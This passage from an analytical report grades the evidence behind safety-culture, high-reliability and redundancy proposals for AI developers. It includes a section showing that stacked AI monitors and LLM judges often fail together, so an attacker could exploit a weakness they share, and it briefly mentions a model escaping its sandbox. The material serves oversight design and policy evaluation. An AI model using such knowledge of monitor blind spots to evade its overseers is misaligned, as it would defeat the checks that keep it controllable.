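The VA also ran a three-year pilot at its Truman medical centre in Missouri, which Sculli and colleagues describe in *A High-Reliability Organization Framework for Health Care* (2022). Truman's death and complication rates improved significantly compared with the VA as a whole. Deaths are a good measure because staff almost always record them. However, the improvement began immediately, which is strange for a programme meant to work by slowly changing habits. One hospital's rates can also shift for many reasons. The rate of serious safety events did not change relative to the rest of the VA.

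In their 2026 review of eleven studies, Morales and colleagues conclude that high-reliability programmes are positively associated with patient safety. They did not grade the quality of the studies, and their discussion is unreliable on the most important outcome, serious safety events. It lists Truman among the places where these events fell, although their own table shows no significant change there. The number of "potential" serious events, where staff had prevented the harm, did fall at Truman.

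They also suggest that studies following the same hospitals over time give a clearer picture than Sawyer and colleagues' comparison between facilities. But the comparison seems better for judging cause, since it comes closer to having a control group.

### What a rise in reports means

Most of these studies depend on staff to report what went wrong, and high-reliability programmes encourage staff to report more. Suppose a hypothetical hospital has 100 harmful events a year, and staff report 30 of them. A programme prevents 20 events and persuades staff to report half of the remaining 80. Reports rise from 30 to 40 even though harm has fallen by a fifth. Reports would also rise to 40 if staff kept reporting 30% of events and harm rose by a third.

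Researchers can be tempted to interpret the number of reported events in whichever way favours the programme. Morales and colleagues treat the fall in reports of potential serious events at Truman, from 103.9 to 41.9 per 10,000 patients, as an improvement. When adverse events rose at the VA's 18 early facilities, they attributed the rise to better reporting and detection. Both explanations are plausible, but if researchers choose between them according to the result, no change in the number of reported events could be evidence against the programme.

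Researchers can avoid this by deciding before the programme starts which counts should rise and which should fall. For example, they might predict more reports of close calls and fewer deaths. Sawyer and colleagues looked at the ratio of close calls to adverse events, which should rise if staff are reporting problems earlier or stopping more of them before they cause harm. The ratio rose at the early facilities by the second year after the programme, but it also rose at the others.

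Another remedy is to look for harm instead of waiting for someone to report it. Randall and colleagues note that this active surveillance finds more events than voluntary reporting, but that some hospitals cannot afford it. Unless all the hospitals in a comparison use the same method, the ones that look hardest will appear the most dangerous. An AI developer that encourages employees to report incidents would face the same problem if a regulator judged it by the number of reports.

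### Grading the package and its parts

In May 2025, AHRQ published its own rapid review, *Examining the impact of implementing high-reliability organization principles on patient safety outcomes* (Fricke, Galligan and colleagues, 2025). The New York State Dental Association's *EHC Issues Report on Patient Safety Practices* (2025) reprints the agency's summary of the findings. The review found that programmes that combine several measures and last at least two years may improve patient safety, but the evidence is weak. AHRQ then asked a panel of experts whether hospitals should adopt the principles, and every member voted that there was not enough evidence to rate them.

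The panel could have chosen "discouraged" but did not, so its vote was not a rejection of the principles. Its standards for evidence were not unusually strict either. Half of its members encouraged hospitals to monitor their supply chains for disruption, although the reviewers had found no study of whether this works. The panel had more studies of high-reliability programmes but was still unwilling to give them a rating. Its concerns included publication bias and the overlap between these programmes and safety measures that hospitals already use.

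The reviews are also less independent than they appear. Fricke and colleagues found only two publications that met their criteria: the Truman study and *Implementing high-reliability organization principles into practice* (Veazie, Peterson and Bourne, 2020), an updated version of the VA's 2019 review. A proposal that cites all three reviews is therefore largely citing evidence from the same hospitals.

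The evidence for the individual principles is even thinner. Truman's programme had ten components, and nobody can tell from its results which of them mattered. No hospital study here measured the separate effect on patients of deference to expertise or reluctance to simplify. One children's hospital introduced a daily safety briefing, a practice close to sensitivity to operations. Communication improved, but staff were no more comfortable sharing errors. At Cincinnati, where serious events fell by 67%, the survey score for open communication also fell. If the programme there prevented harm, it may not have done so by getting people to speak up.

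Specific practices are easier to test. I-PASS, for example, is a set format for handing a patient over to the next clinician. It covers how ill the patient is, what needs doing and what might go wrong, and the person taking over repeats the information back. AHRQ's reviewers found ten studies of it, two of them randomized trials, and judged with moderate certainty that it can reduce medical errors and harm. But hospitals usually introduced other changes alongside the format.

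| Claim | Best evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The whole package improves culture scores and reporting | Sawyer and colleagues' comparison of early and later VA facilities | Correlation, approaching a natural experiment |
| The whole package reduces serious harm | Falls at participating hospitals; the comparisons between hospitals are inconclusive | Case study |
| Hospitals with stronger safety cultures have less harm | Randall and colleagues' survey of 25 hospitals | Correlation |
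| Any one of the five principles reduces harm by itself | No study that isolates a principle | Assertion |
| Structured handovers reduce medical errors | Two randomized trials and eight other studies of I-PASS | Controlled trial |

The package probably gets staff to report more. It may well reduce serious harm too, but the size of that effect is unknown. A proposal that an AI developer should "become a high-reliability organization" therefore rests on case-study evidence from hospitals, which may or may not transfer to AI. If the proposal names a particular practice, the grade of its evidence depends on whether anyone has tested that practice.

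## Checking claims about complexity, coupling and redundancy

High-reliability theorists and normal accident theorists disagree about David Robinson's advice that AI developers should back up each safeguard with others. We can settle part of the disagreement with evidence if we first break normal accident theory into smaller claims.

The broad claim is that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. This is almost impossible to refute, because a believer can always say that a plant with a clean record has not had its accident yet. It is easier to test the narrower claims that complexity raises accident rates, that backups fail together, and that added safeguards create new ways to fail. Researchers have tested the claim about backups far more thoroughly than the other two.

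### Accident rates at refineries

The best-known statistical test of normal accident theory is Frederick Wolf's work on American oil refineries. In *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001), Wolf observed that very few tests of the theory had appeared since Perrow's book came out in 1984. His follow-up, *Normal accident theory validated* (2002), covered 70 refineries from 1993 to 1997 and found a statistically significant relationship (p = 0.01) between a refinery's resources and how reliably it avoided accidental releases of hazardous substances. Wolf suggested that tight coupling may come partly from managers' budget decisions, not only from the refining process.

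"Validated" seems too strong. The result is a correlation, and refineries with less money may also have older equipment. Many accidental releases are presumably ordinary breakdowns, which Perrow's theory does not try to explain. A regulator also couldn't do much with the finding, because a comparison among refineries doesn't show how much complexity is too much, let alone where an AI developer would fall on Perrow's grid.

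### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

The claim about backups has much better evidence, most of it from software. In N-version programming, several teams separately write a program to do the same job. A computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer, so one team's mistake should do no harm. The method should greatly improve reliability if the versions fail independently, meaning that a failure in one doesn't make a failure in another more likely.

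In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with one another. Each program then had to pass 200 test cases, which differed between programs so that the tests would not filter out shared mistakes. The researchers then ran all the programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

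Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that if failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs.

About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's limited precision. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the same mistakes as the others.

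Programs could fail together even when their mistakes were different. Knight and Leveson explain in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that certain inputs led the programs through related calculations, and separate mistakes in those calculations showed up at the same time. So checking that two safeguards have different bugs does not show that they will fail independently.

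The reply mainly addressed Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and several former students. These critics had argued that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered that a NASA group, which included one of the critics, had since tested 20 programs from four universities. They said the group had used a process close to the one the critics favoured and had also rejected the hypothesis that the programs fail independently.

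Backups can still be useful despite this, and Knight and Leveson did not claim otherwise. In their experiment, a single program failed on about 700 inputs per million on average, and a majority vote among three programs failed on about 40. Their failure rates imply that three independent programs would have failed on about one. Voting therefore cut failures by a factor of roughly 17, whereas independence would have cut them by a factor of more than 600. These ratios come from one small problem and shouldn't be applied to other systems. Butler and Finelli add in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming independence where the required reliability is extremely high.

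### Why the third safeguard may add little

Suppose an AI developer has three safeguards against misuse of a model, and each misses 10% of attacks. If they fail independently, 1 in 1,000 attacks gets past all three (10% of 10% of 10%). Even a small overlap in the attacks they miss would quickly remove the benefit of the extra layers.

Now suppose that the safeguards have a fifth of their failures in common, because the same attacks beat all of them. Those attacks alone make up 2% of the total. The general formula is

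*P* ≈ *sp* + [(1 − *s*)*p*]ⁿ

where *P* is the share of attacks that get through, *p* is the share that each safeguard misses, *s* is the fraction of those misses that all the safeguards have in common, and *n* is the number of safeguards. Here it gives 0.2 × 0.1 + (0.8 × 0.1)³, which is about 0.0205, or roughly 1 attack in 50.

| Safeguards | Attacks that get through if failures are independent | Attacks that get through with a fifth of failures in common |
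|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 38 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 49 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 50 |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 50 |

The second safeguard is well worth having, but the third helps only a little and any others do almost nothing. With three safeguards, halving the overlap would be much better than adding more, and about 1 attack in 93 would then get through.

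Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give two extreme cases for ten layers that each fail 10% of the time. The chance that all ten fail is 1 in 10 billion if the layers are independent, and 1 in 10 if they always fail together. They also compared seven techniques for making AI systems safe against seven conditions that might defeat them, and tentatively concluded that many of the techniques share failure conditions. Their analysis was theoretical, so it can't provide a value for *s*.

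A developer could estimate the overlap by collecting the attacks that beat one safeguard and trying them on another. If the two are independent, the second safeguard will miss 10% of those attacks. In the invented example, it would miss about 26%. Testing each safeguard separately would not reveal this difference.

The same problem affects repeated checks on an AI system's answers. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, works through a theoretical case in which half of the answers are wrong at the start and each check accepts 30% of the wrong ones on average. Some wrong answers are more convincing than others. A forecast that assumes the checks are independent is correct after one check. After five, it predicts that 0.24% of the accepted answers will be wrong, while the true figure is 4.7%, about 20 times as many. The forecast is too low because the wrong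 answers that pass the early checks tend to be the more convincing ones, which later checks are also more likely to accept.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

Researchers have measured how much AI systems' failures overlap many times since 2025. In the study closest to the original experiment, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's missile specification to AI coding agents. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the acceptance tests. On a million inputs, two or more of these programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently.

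Mixing agents from different systems did not reliably help. Of the 158 pairs in which the programs came from different agent systems and both failed at least once, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them.

Ron and colleagues are nevertheless enthusiastic about the method, since having the programs vote in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. This drop is less impressive than it looks, because a single bad program accounted for more than half of all the failures, and discarding it would have lowered the average to about 173. Voting protects well against one bad program, but the worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs, apparently because at least two of their members had the same fault.

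*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used a broader set of 224 programming problems and twelve models. Voting achieved only 43% to 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30% when all versions came from the same model. Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest input a problem permits. This is discouraging because safeguards are often needed most in unusual situations.

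Developers also use language models as judges of other models' work, and panels of judges have the same weakness. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven model families whether one sentence followed from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, when independence predicts fewer than one. Kohli converts the overlap into a number of effective votes:

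effective votes = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

where *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the answer is 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never bring it above about 2.6.

Kohli's figures may exaggerate the problem somewhat. An answer counted as correct if most of 100 people had chosen it, and people disagreed on many of the questions, so some of the "errors" could be reasonable readings. But other tasks give similar numbers. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product data for online shops, 21 judges were worth about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation between errors was 0.53 for judges from the same model family and 0.34 for judges from different families, so mixing families helped, but the errors were still far from independent.

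Whether a panel is worth having depends on how it compares with using a single model. The *SynthAVE* panel beat each of its members. By contrast, in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

People's mistakes are correlated too, though perhaps less strongly. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three leading models and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

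It is unclear whether better models will make more independent errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected from random guessing. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite for code, where stronger models' failures were more distinct. The two studies measured different things (choosing the same wrong option and failing the same test), so I would not assume a trend in either direction.

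Most of these studies also used models that have since been replaced, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) cautions against applying its correlations to larger or different panels. A developer that relies on several models would have to measure the overlap between those particular models.

### One model checking another

Shared mistakes are a particular problem when one model checks another, because the checker marks the wrong answer as right. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company.

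Having another company's model check an AI model's work may catch more errors. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing that one model had produced. Two reviews by that model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by it and one by a leading model from another company found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the other company's model, which may just have been the better reviewer. A cheaper outside model did no better than the original model reviewing its own work.

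Han argues that such tests should use the mistakes a model actually makes, since a similar checker is likely to overlook them. Song planted the errors, so the experiment could understate the advantage of an outside checker. Even the better pair missed 43% of the planted errors.

If a safety plan lists three AI monitors, a regulator shouldn't count them as three independent safeguards without evidence of how often they fail together. Han recommends checks that rely on a different source of evidence, such as running the code. That seems sensible, though Han's support for it is mostly theoretical. None of these experiments involved an attacker. An attacker looking for a weakness that all the monitors share may find one that ordinary questions would rarely expose.

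### Safeguards that create new dangers

Normal accident theorists also claim that an extra safeguard can cause an accident, not just fail to prevent one, and there are clear examples. Dulac and colleagues describe how a piece of zirconium that engineers had added to the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan for safety broke off in 1966 and blocked the coolant, which caused part of the core to melt.

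A backup can also encourage people to take risks. The space shuttle Challenger had a second O-ring, or rubber seal, behind the first. Leveson and colleagues write that confidence in the second seal contributed to the decision to launch in cold weather, and that the failure of the first seal then led to the failure of the second.

In 2004, Scott Sagan made a similar argument about guards at nuclear sites. Adding guards can make a site less secure because any of them might help a thief, because each may slack off, believing the others are watching, and because managers who feel well protected may take more risks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that outsiders attempt a theft in 2% of years, that each guard independently misses 10% of attempts, and that each guard has a 0.1% chance per year of letting thieves in. The yearly chance of a theft is then 0.3% with one guard, 0.22% with two, and 0.3%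 again with three.

These cases and calculations show that an added safeguard can backfire, but not how often. Anyone proposing another safeguard should state what new access, complexity or complacency it might bring.

### Designing complexity and coupling down

Leveson and colleagues accept much of this criticism of redundancy but reject Perrow's conclusion that accidents are inevitable. Backups are only one way to make a system safer, and many other ways also make it simpler. Engineers can replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, or use connectors that only fit together the right way. Engineers also don't have to foresee every accident to prepare for one. Dulac and colleagues point out that a ship can carry lifeboats without anyone having predicted all the ways it might sink.

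This is a good objection to the word "inevitable". Complexity and coupling are partly choices, and two plants in the same industry can differ in both. Leveson and colleagues go further and rank redundancy among the least effective and most costly approaches to safety, but they cite Leveson's own textbook for this, so a reader would need to check the evidence there.

The obvious reply is that engineers had reasons for building complex, tightly coupled systems. Leveson and colleagues concede that simpler, more loosely coupled designs are often less efficient and may not do the job acceptably. Dulac and colleagues are more hopeful, saying that such designs can usually achieve the same basic goals, but they also describe a trade-off between safety and performance.

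Perrow also recommended simpler and looser designs where possible, so the remaining disagreement is largely about whether organizations will accept the drawbacks. Wolf suggests that tight coupling can result from budget decisions, which gives some reason to doubt that they will. Anyone proposing to simplify an AI developer's systems should therefore explain what performance the developer would lose, and why it would accept that loss while its competitors did not.

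## Checking claims about safety culture

Anyone who advises an AI developer to strengthen its safety culture assumes that organizations with better cultures have fewer accidents, and that managers can deliberately improve a culture. There is plenty of evidence on the first assumption but little on the second. Nearly all the evidence comes from surveys of safety climate, because shared values are hard to measure directly.

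### What a climate survey can show

Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, surveyed staff at American nuclear plants. One question asked how far they agreed, on a seven-point scale, that "nuclear safety takes priority over production goals". Researchers usually average such answers for each team or site, check that colleagues gave broadly similar answers, and compare the averages with accident records.

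Studies of safety climate report the result as a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. A negative correlation means that workplaces with better climates had fewer accidents. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation that the two measures have in common, so a correlation of −0.3 accounts for 9% of the variation in accident rates, and everything else, including luck, accounts for the other 91%.

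Such a correlation is weak but has some use. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 60% of workplaces with below-average safety climates will have above-average accident rates, compared with 40% of workplaces with above-average climates. An inspector who can visit only a few sites would do somewhat better by starting with the lowest-scoring sites than by picking at random, but would often be wrong about a particular site.

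A correlation between safety climate and accident rates can't show that a good climate prevents accidents. Confounders such as newer equipment may explain the correlation. Accidents may also change the climate, since people who have just seen a colleague break an arm will probably think less of their employer's commitment to safety.

### Climate and injuries

The main figures come from three meta-analyses, which pool the results of many earlier studies: Clarke (2006), *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) and *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010). They draw on some of the same studies, so their results are not independent.

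| Meta-analysis | What it compared | Studies | Sample | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christian and colleagues | Group climate and injuries or accidents | 13 | 421 groups | −0.39 |
| Christian and colleagues | Individuals' views of climate and injuries or accidents | 27 | 27,639 people | −0.14 |
| Beus and colleagues | Group climate and later injuries | 11 | 448 groups | −0.24 |
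| Beus and colleagues | Injuries and later group climate | 10 | 251 groups | −0.29 |
| Beus and colleagues | Injuries and individuals' later views of climate | 32 | 16,011 people | −0.16 |

A "corrected" correlation is an estimate of what the correlation would be if the measures were more reliable. Christian and colleagues' figure for groups was −0.34 before correction. The uncorrected figure is the better guide to how well a real survey would pick out dangerous workplaces.

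Most of the studies that Christian and colleagues collected measured safety climate and accidents at about the same time, often by asking about accidents that had already happened. Clarke treated studies of past accidents as a weaker way of testing whether climate affects accidents. Beus and colleagues argue that such studies instead test whether accidents affect climate, which seems right.

They conclude that injuries predict climate (−0.29) better than climate predicts injuries (−0.24), but the difference is too small to support this. Before correction, the 95% confidence intervals overlap almost completely, running from −0.41 to −0.10 and from −0.37 to −0.07. Clarke found the opposite. As Morrow and colleagues report the figures, the correlation was −0.22 in 25 studies of past accidents and −0.35 in six studies that measured climate first. The difference may arise because Clarke mixed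 studies of individuals with studies of groups, and individuals' views are only weakly related to past injuries. The safest conclusion is that climate and injuries probably influence each other.

Clarke considered the links to accidents weak overall, and found that they held up across settings only in studies that measured climate before the accidents. Even for studies of that kind, Beus and colleagues estimate that the true correlation between climate and later injuries could be anywhere from −0.65 to 0.18, depending on the workplace. In some workplaces, then, a good climate may not go with fewer injuries, and nobody has shown whether an AI developer would resemble them.

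Faulty measurement could bias these figures in either direction. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit suggesting that employees may leave up to two thirds of injuries and illnesses unreported, partly for fear of punishment. If fearful workplaces hide more injuries, the true link with safety climate is stronger than it looks. But many surveys include questions that have little to do with climate, such as how dangerous the job is. These could inflate the link, because people in dangerous jobs both get hurt more and describe their jobs as dangerous. In studies where the injuries came first, surveys with more of these questions had stronger correlations with injuries.

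Studies of how safely people behave report larger correlations, around 0.5 in Christian and colleagues' meta-analysis. However, in studies of individuals, 92% of the measures of behaviour and accidents came from the employees themselves. Someone who tends to answer positively will rate both the company's attitude to safety and their own behaviour highly. A better study, by Neal and Griffin, followed hospital staff for five years. Morrow and colleagues report that climate predicted staff's motivation to work safely, which in turn affected their behaviour, and that behaviour predicted accidents a year later, but climate itself did not. This fits the warning in *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship* (2004) that the path from climate through behaviour to accidents is less clear than researchers commonly assume.

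### American nuclear plants

Morrow and colleagues provide a more relevant test, because AI proposals often cite nuclear power as a model. In the summer of 2010 they surveyed 2,876 people at 63 sites, which was 97% of the operating plants in the United States. They said they were measuring safety culture, although other researchers call what this kind of survey measures safety climate. They compared each site's average score with 11 measures of performance in 2010 and again in 2011. Bold figures in the table are statistically significant.

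| Measure | Correlation in 2010 | Correlation in 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned emergency shutdowns | **−0.37** | **−0.27** |
| Safety concerns that staff took to the regulator | −0.21 | **−0.36** |
| Inspection findings with a wider underlying cause | **−0.39** | −0.20 |
| Findings that inspectors attributed to human performance | **−0.28** | −0.12 |
| Findings that inspectors attributed to poor handling of problems | **−0.37** | **−0.27** |
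| Recurring problems that the plant had not dealt with adequately | −0.23 | **−0.26** |
| Level of extra oversight by the regulator | −0.23 | **−0.30** |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | **−0.27** | **−0.45** |
| Human error rate | **−0.36** | −0.22 |
| Power production lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | **−0.31** |
| Worker accident rate | 0.01 | −0.25 |

Six measures correlated with the culture score in 2010 and seven in 2011. Three of the 2010 correlations were no longer significant a year later: those with all inspection findings with a wider cause, findings about human performance, and the human error rate. The links may still have existed, because estimates from only 63 sites are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the 2010 correlation with human performance findings runs from about −0.49 to −0.03, so the weaker correlation in 2011 could easily be due to chance.

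Chance is a poor explanation for the table as a whole. If culture were unrelated to performance, about one of the 22 correlations would be significant by chance, but 13 are. This comparison is rough because the measures overlap, but 21 of the 22 correlations are also in the expected direction.

Some of the correlations are weaker evidence than others. When inspectors trace a finding to a wider cause, such as poor control of maintenance work, they are partly judging the plant's culture themselves, so a correlation with the survey may only show that inspectors and staff noticed the same problems. Emergency shutdowns and chemical impurities depend much less on anyone's opinion, and each correlated with the survey in both years.

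Morrow and colleagues also report that the nine parts of the survey together explain 23% to 52% of the variation in most of the 2010 measures. These figures are too high, because nine sets of random numbers would explain about 15% of the variation among 63 sites. After the standard adjustment for this, the figures in their tables are 10% to 43% for the same measures, and most of those for 2011 are close to zero.

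A single survey cannot establish cause, as the researchers acknowledge, so this evidence is graded as a correlation. It is better than most correlations because it covers almost a whole industry and includes results from the following year. It still can't show whether culture prevents meltdowns, because the data include no meltdowns.

### From injuries to catastrophes

The worker accident rate was the only measure in the nuclear study that did not correlate significantly with the culture score in either year. Most research into safety climate depends on this kind of measure. Apparently, a plant can be good at preventing worker accidents without being equally good at running a reactor.

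The best-known example of this gap is BP's Texas City refinery, which exploded in March 2005. BP had treated the refinery's low injury rates as a sign that it was safe. But injury rates mostly reflect common mishaps such as slips and falls. They reveal very little about process safety, which means keeping flammable and toxic materials under control. Better boots and gloves can lower a company's injury rate without making an explosion any less likely.

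After the Texas City explosion, researchers began asking about process safety directly. *Leading and lagging* (Payne, Bergman and colleagues, 2010) studied 7,728 employees at 62 sites of one large manufacturer. Employees answered 12 questions, some taken from a survey of BP's refineries after the explosion. The study compared their answers with each site's spills, fires and property damage in the year before and the year after they responded.

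Good routine housekeeping was the factor most consistently linked to fewer incidents, with correlations of about −0.3 to −0.4 with the more serious environmental releases and with some fires. Sites where staff said managers fixed problems promptly also had fewer of the more serious releases. Most of the other questions showed no clear link. Payne and colleagues calculated 96 correlations for environmental releases alone and found seven that were significant, when about five would be expected by chance. Four of the seven involved housekeeping, so that link may well be real, but the others deserve less confidence.

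Some AI proposals would let any employee halt dangerous work. Payne and colleagues asked whether operators at 62 sites had the power to take corrective action, including shutting down, when safety devices failed. The answers had almost no correlation with environmental releases (between −0.06 and 0.06). These results don't support such proposals, but a study of this size could have missed a modest benefit, and a right to stop work might matter mainly in rare emergencies.

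The study could not examine the worst accidents either, because incidents in the top category, which included property damage above $150,000, were so rare that Payne and colleagues left them out. A catastrophe like Texas City would be far rarer. Even researchers trying to close the gap between injuries and catastrophes therefore have to assume that smaller spills and fires have the same causes as disasters, though this is more plausible than assuming it of slips and falls.

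An AI developer could make the same mistake as BP. If its chatbot gives fewer rude or false answers each year, the developer learns little from that trend about whether an untested model could escape its sandbox.

### Whether managers can change a culture

Even if a good safety culture prevented accidents, a proposal to improve a company's culture would still need a method that works and evidence that harm falls when survey scores rise. A company could raise its scores by teaching employees which answers managers like, without reducing accidents.

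Improving safety culture could prevent a worthwhile number of shutdowns if culture does affect them. American nuclear sites averaged 1.05 unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 hours of reactor operation in 2010. If managers could raise a site's culture score by half a standard deviation, and the whole correlation of −0.37 reflected an effect of culture on shutdowns, the average site would have about 0.8 shutdowns, a fall of more than a fifth. Both assumptions are optimistic. If culture caused only half of the correlation, the benefit would be half as large.

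When the VA introduced its programme to change hospital culture, some culture scores rose almost as much at facilities that joined later as at those that joined early, and serious harm did not differ significantly between the two groups. A narrower experiment by the psychologist Dov Zohar, published in 2002, is more encouraging. Zohar gave supervisors at an equipment maintenance company weekly feedback on how often they talked to their workers about safety, and compared their teams with teams whose supervisors received no feedback. The supervisors who received feedback talked about safety more often, and their teams' minor injuries fell and climate scores improved.

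Zohar's study is much better evidence than a correlation, but it tested changing a specific habit of supervisors. The result supports giving supervisors feedback, at least where minor injuries are common, more than it supports a general campaign to improve culture.

It is also hard to separate culture from the other things managers do. *How it safety climate formed* (He et al., 2019) divides the influences on safety climate into working conditions, relationships at work and employees' personalities. Managers who improve working conditions may therefore raise climate scores and prevent accidents without one causing the other.

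J. N. Sorensen's 2002 review for advisers to the US nuclear regulator concluded that it was unclear how regulators could foster a strong safety culture. Morrow and colleagues add that organizations with quite different cultures may be equally safe, and that there is no established score at which a culture counts as healthy. A rule requiring AI developers to have a "strong safety culture" would therefore be very hard to enforce.

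### Risk-culture scores for AI developers

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) seems to measure AI developers' cultures. It examined documents in which 12 AI companies explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. On risk culture, Nvidia scored 75%, Anthropic and xAI each scored 50%, Google DeepMind scored 25%, and the other eight scored 10% or lower.

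Stelling and colleagues scored only the companies' published text. They looked for a commitment to build a strong risk culture, or for things that contribute to one, such as risk training and safety drills. A score of 0% means that they found no mention of the subject. They did not survey employees or count incidents, so the scores do not measure culture or safety, and they do not show that eight of these companies have poor safety cultures.

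Anthropic earned one of the higher scores, 50%, for promising regular training in information security. xAI earned the same score for text about possibly surveying its employees on future developments in AI. Yet Stelling and colleagues report that xAI released Grok 4 without the usual safety documentation, despite a commitment in its framework to share test results. They acknowledge that their method may overrate companies that break their promises and underrate those that do more than they publish.

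The label matters too. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 0% on risk culture but 90% on "speak-up culture", which covers whistleblowing and whether staff can raise concerns. Morrow and colleagues counted willingness to raise concerns as part of safety culture. By their definition, G42's text covers an important part of the subject, and someone who quoted only the 0% would mislead readers. (Stelling and colleagues work for SaferAI, which helped G42 write its framework.)

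OpenAI's 10% score on risk culture reflects how little it had written on the subject in one document. David Robinson's view that OpenAI's culture is broken describes how people there worked, so the score doesn't confirm it. OpenAI could have a good culture and a poor document, or the reverse. The scores also go out of date. Anthropic's is for a May 2025 policy that the company replaced in February 2026.

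Citing these scores as evidence of danger requires two further assumptions, that the text reflects the company's actual culture and that the culture affects the risk of catastrophe. Nobody has tested the first for AI developers, and the research on nuclear plants and factories does not establish the second. Rewarding high scores could also backfire, because a company could raise its score by adding a few paragraphs about drills it never holds.

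The scores are more useful for finding promises that somebody can check. For example, if a developer has promised regular safety drills, a regulator can ask when it held the last one, what went wrong, and what it changed afterwards. Under California's SB-53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework. This gives published commitments some force, but may also encourage companies to keep them vague.

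## Checking claims about inspections, independent audits and checklists

Inspections, audits and checklists are easier to test than a safety culture, because a regulator can require them at some organizations and not at others. Researchers have compared such organizations several times, so some practices that AI proposals bundle with the large theories have much better evidence than the theories themselves. These findings are relevant to current policy. News From The States' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, and American proposals differ on who should choose and pay the auditors.

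### Inspections assigned by lottery

California's workplace safety agency selects some firms in dangerous industries at random for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar firms that the agency did not select. Injuries fell 9.5% and the cost of injury claims fell 26% after an inspection, relative to the comparison group. The inspections had no detectable effect on the firms' sales, employment or survival.

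The U.S. Department of Labor's review of the same title rates this evidence as moderate. The researchers did not know the full list from which the agency had drawn its names, so they built a comparison group by matching firms on industry, region and a few other features. The study is therefore a natural experiment, but a good one, because injuries had followed similar trends in both groups before the inspections.

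The same three researchers later studied a true lottery, in which the federal safety agency, OSHA, drew lots to decide which workplaces to inspect. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* summarizes the study, which covered 13,251 American workplaces with injury rates two to four times the national average. Workplaces that OSHA selected had 3% fewer serious injuries over the next few years (p = 0.07), which implies a 95% confidence interval from about 6% fewer injuries to roughly no change.

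California's 9.5% therefore looks too high as a forecast for other programmes, though the two studies counted different kinds of injury. The 3% probably understates the effect of an actual visit, because OSHA never reached about a fifth of the workplaces selected for inspection and did inspect about a quarter of those not selected within three years. Arnold Ventures corrects for the missed visits and gets a 4% reduction, or 0.8 fewer serious injuries per inspection. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, so if the effect is real, the agency paid a little over $4,000 for each serious injury it prevented.

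Neither result shows whether inspections would work without penalties. An inspector may help a manager notice a hazard, or the manager may fix it to avoid a fine, and an average over all inspections combines the two effects. Comparing fined workplaces with unfined ones would not separate the two effects, because inspectors fine workplaces where they find violations, and those workplaces have the most to fix. These studies therefore offer little support for advisory visits to AI developers by inspectors who can't impose penalties.

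### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Many industries rely on private auditors instead of government inspectors, usually hired by the companies they audit. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different arrangement in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

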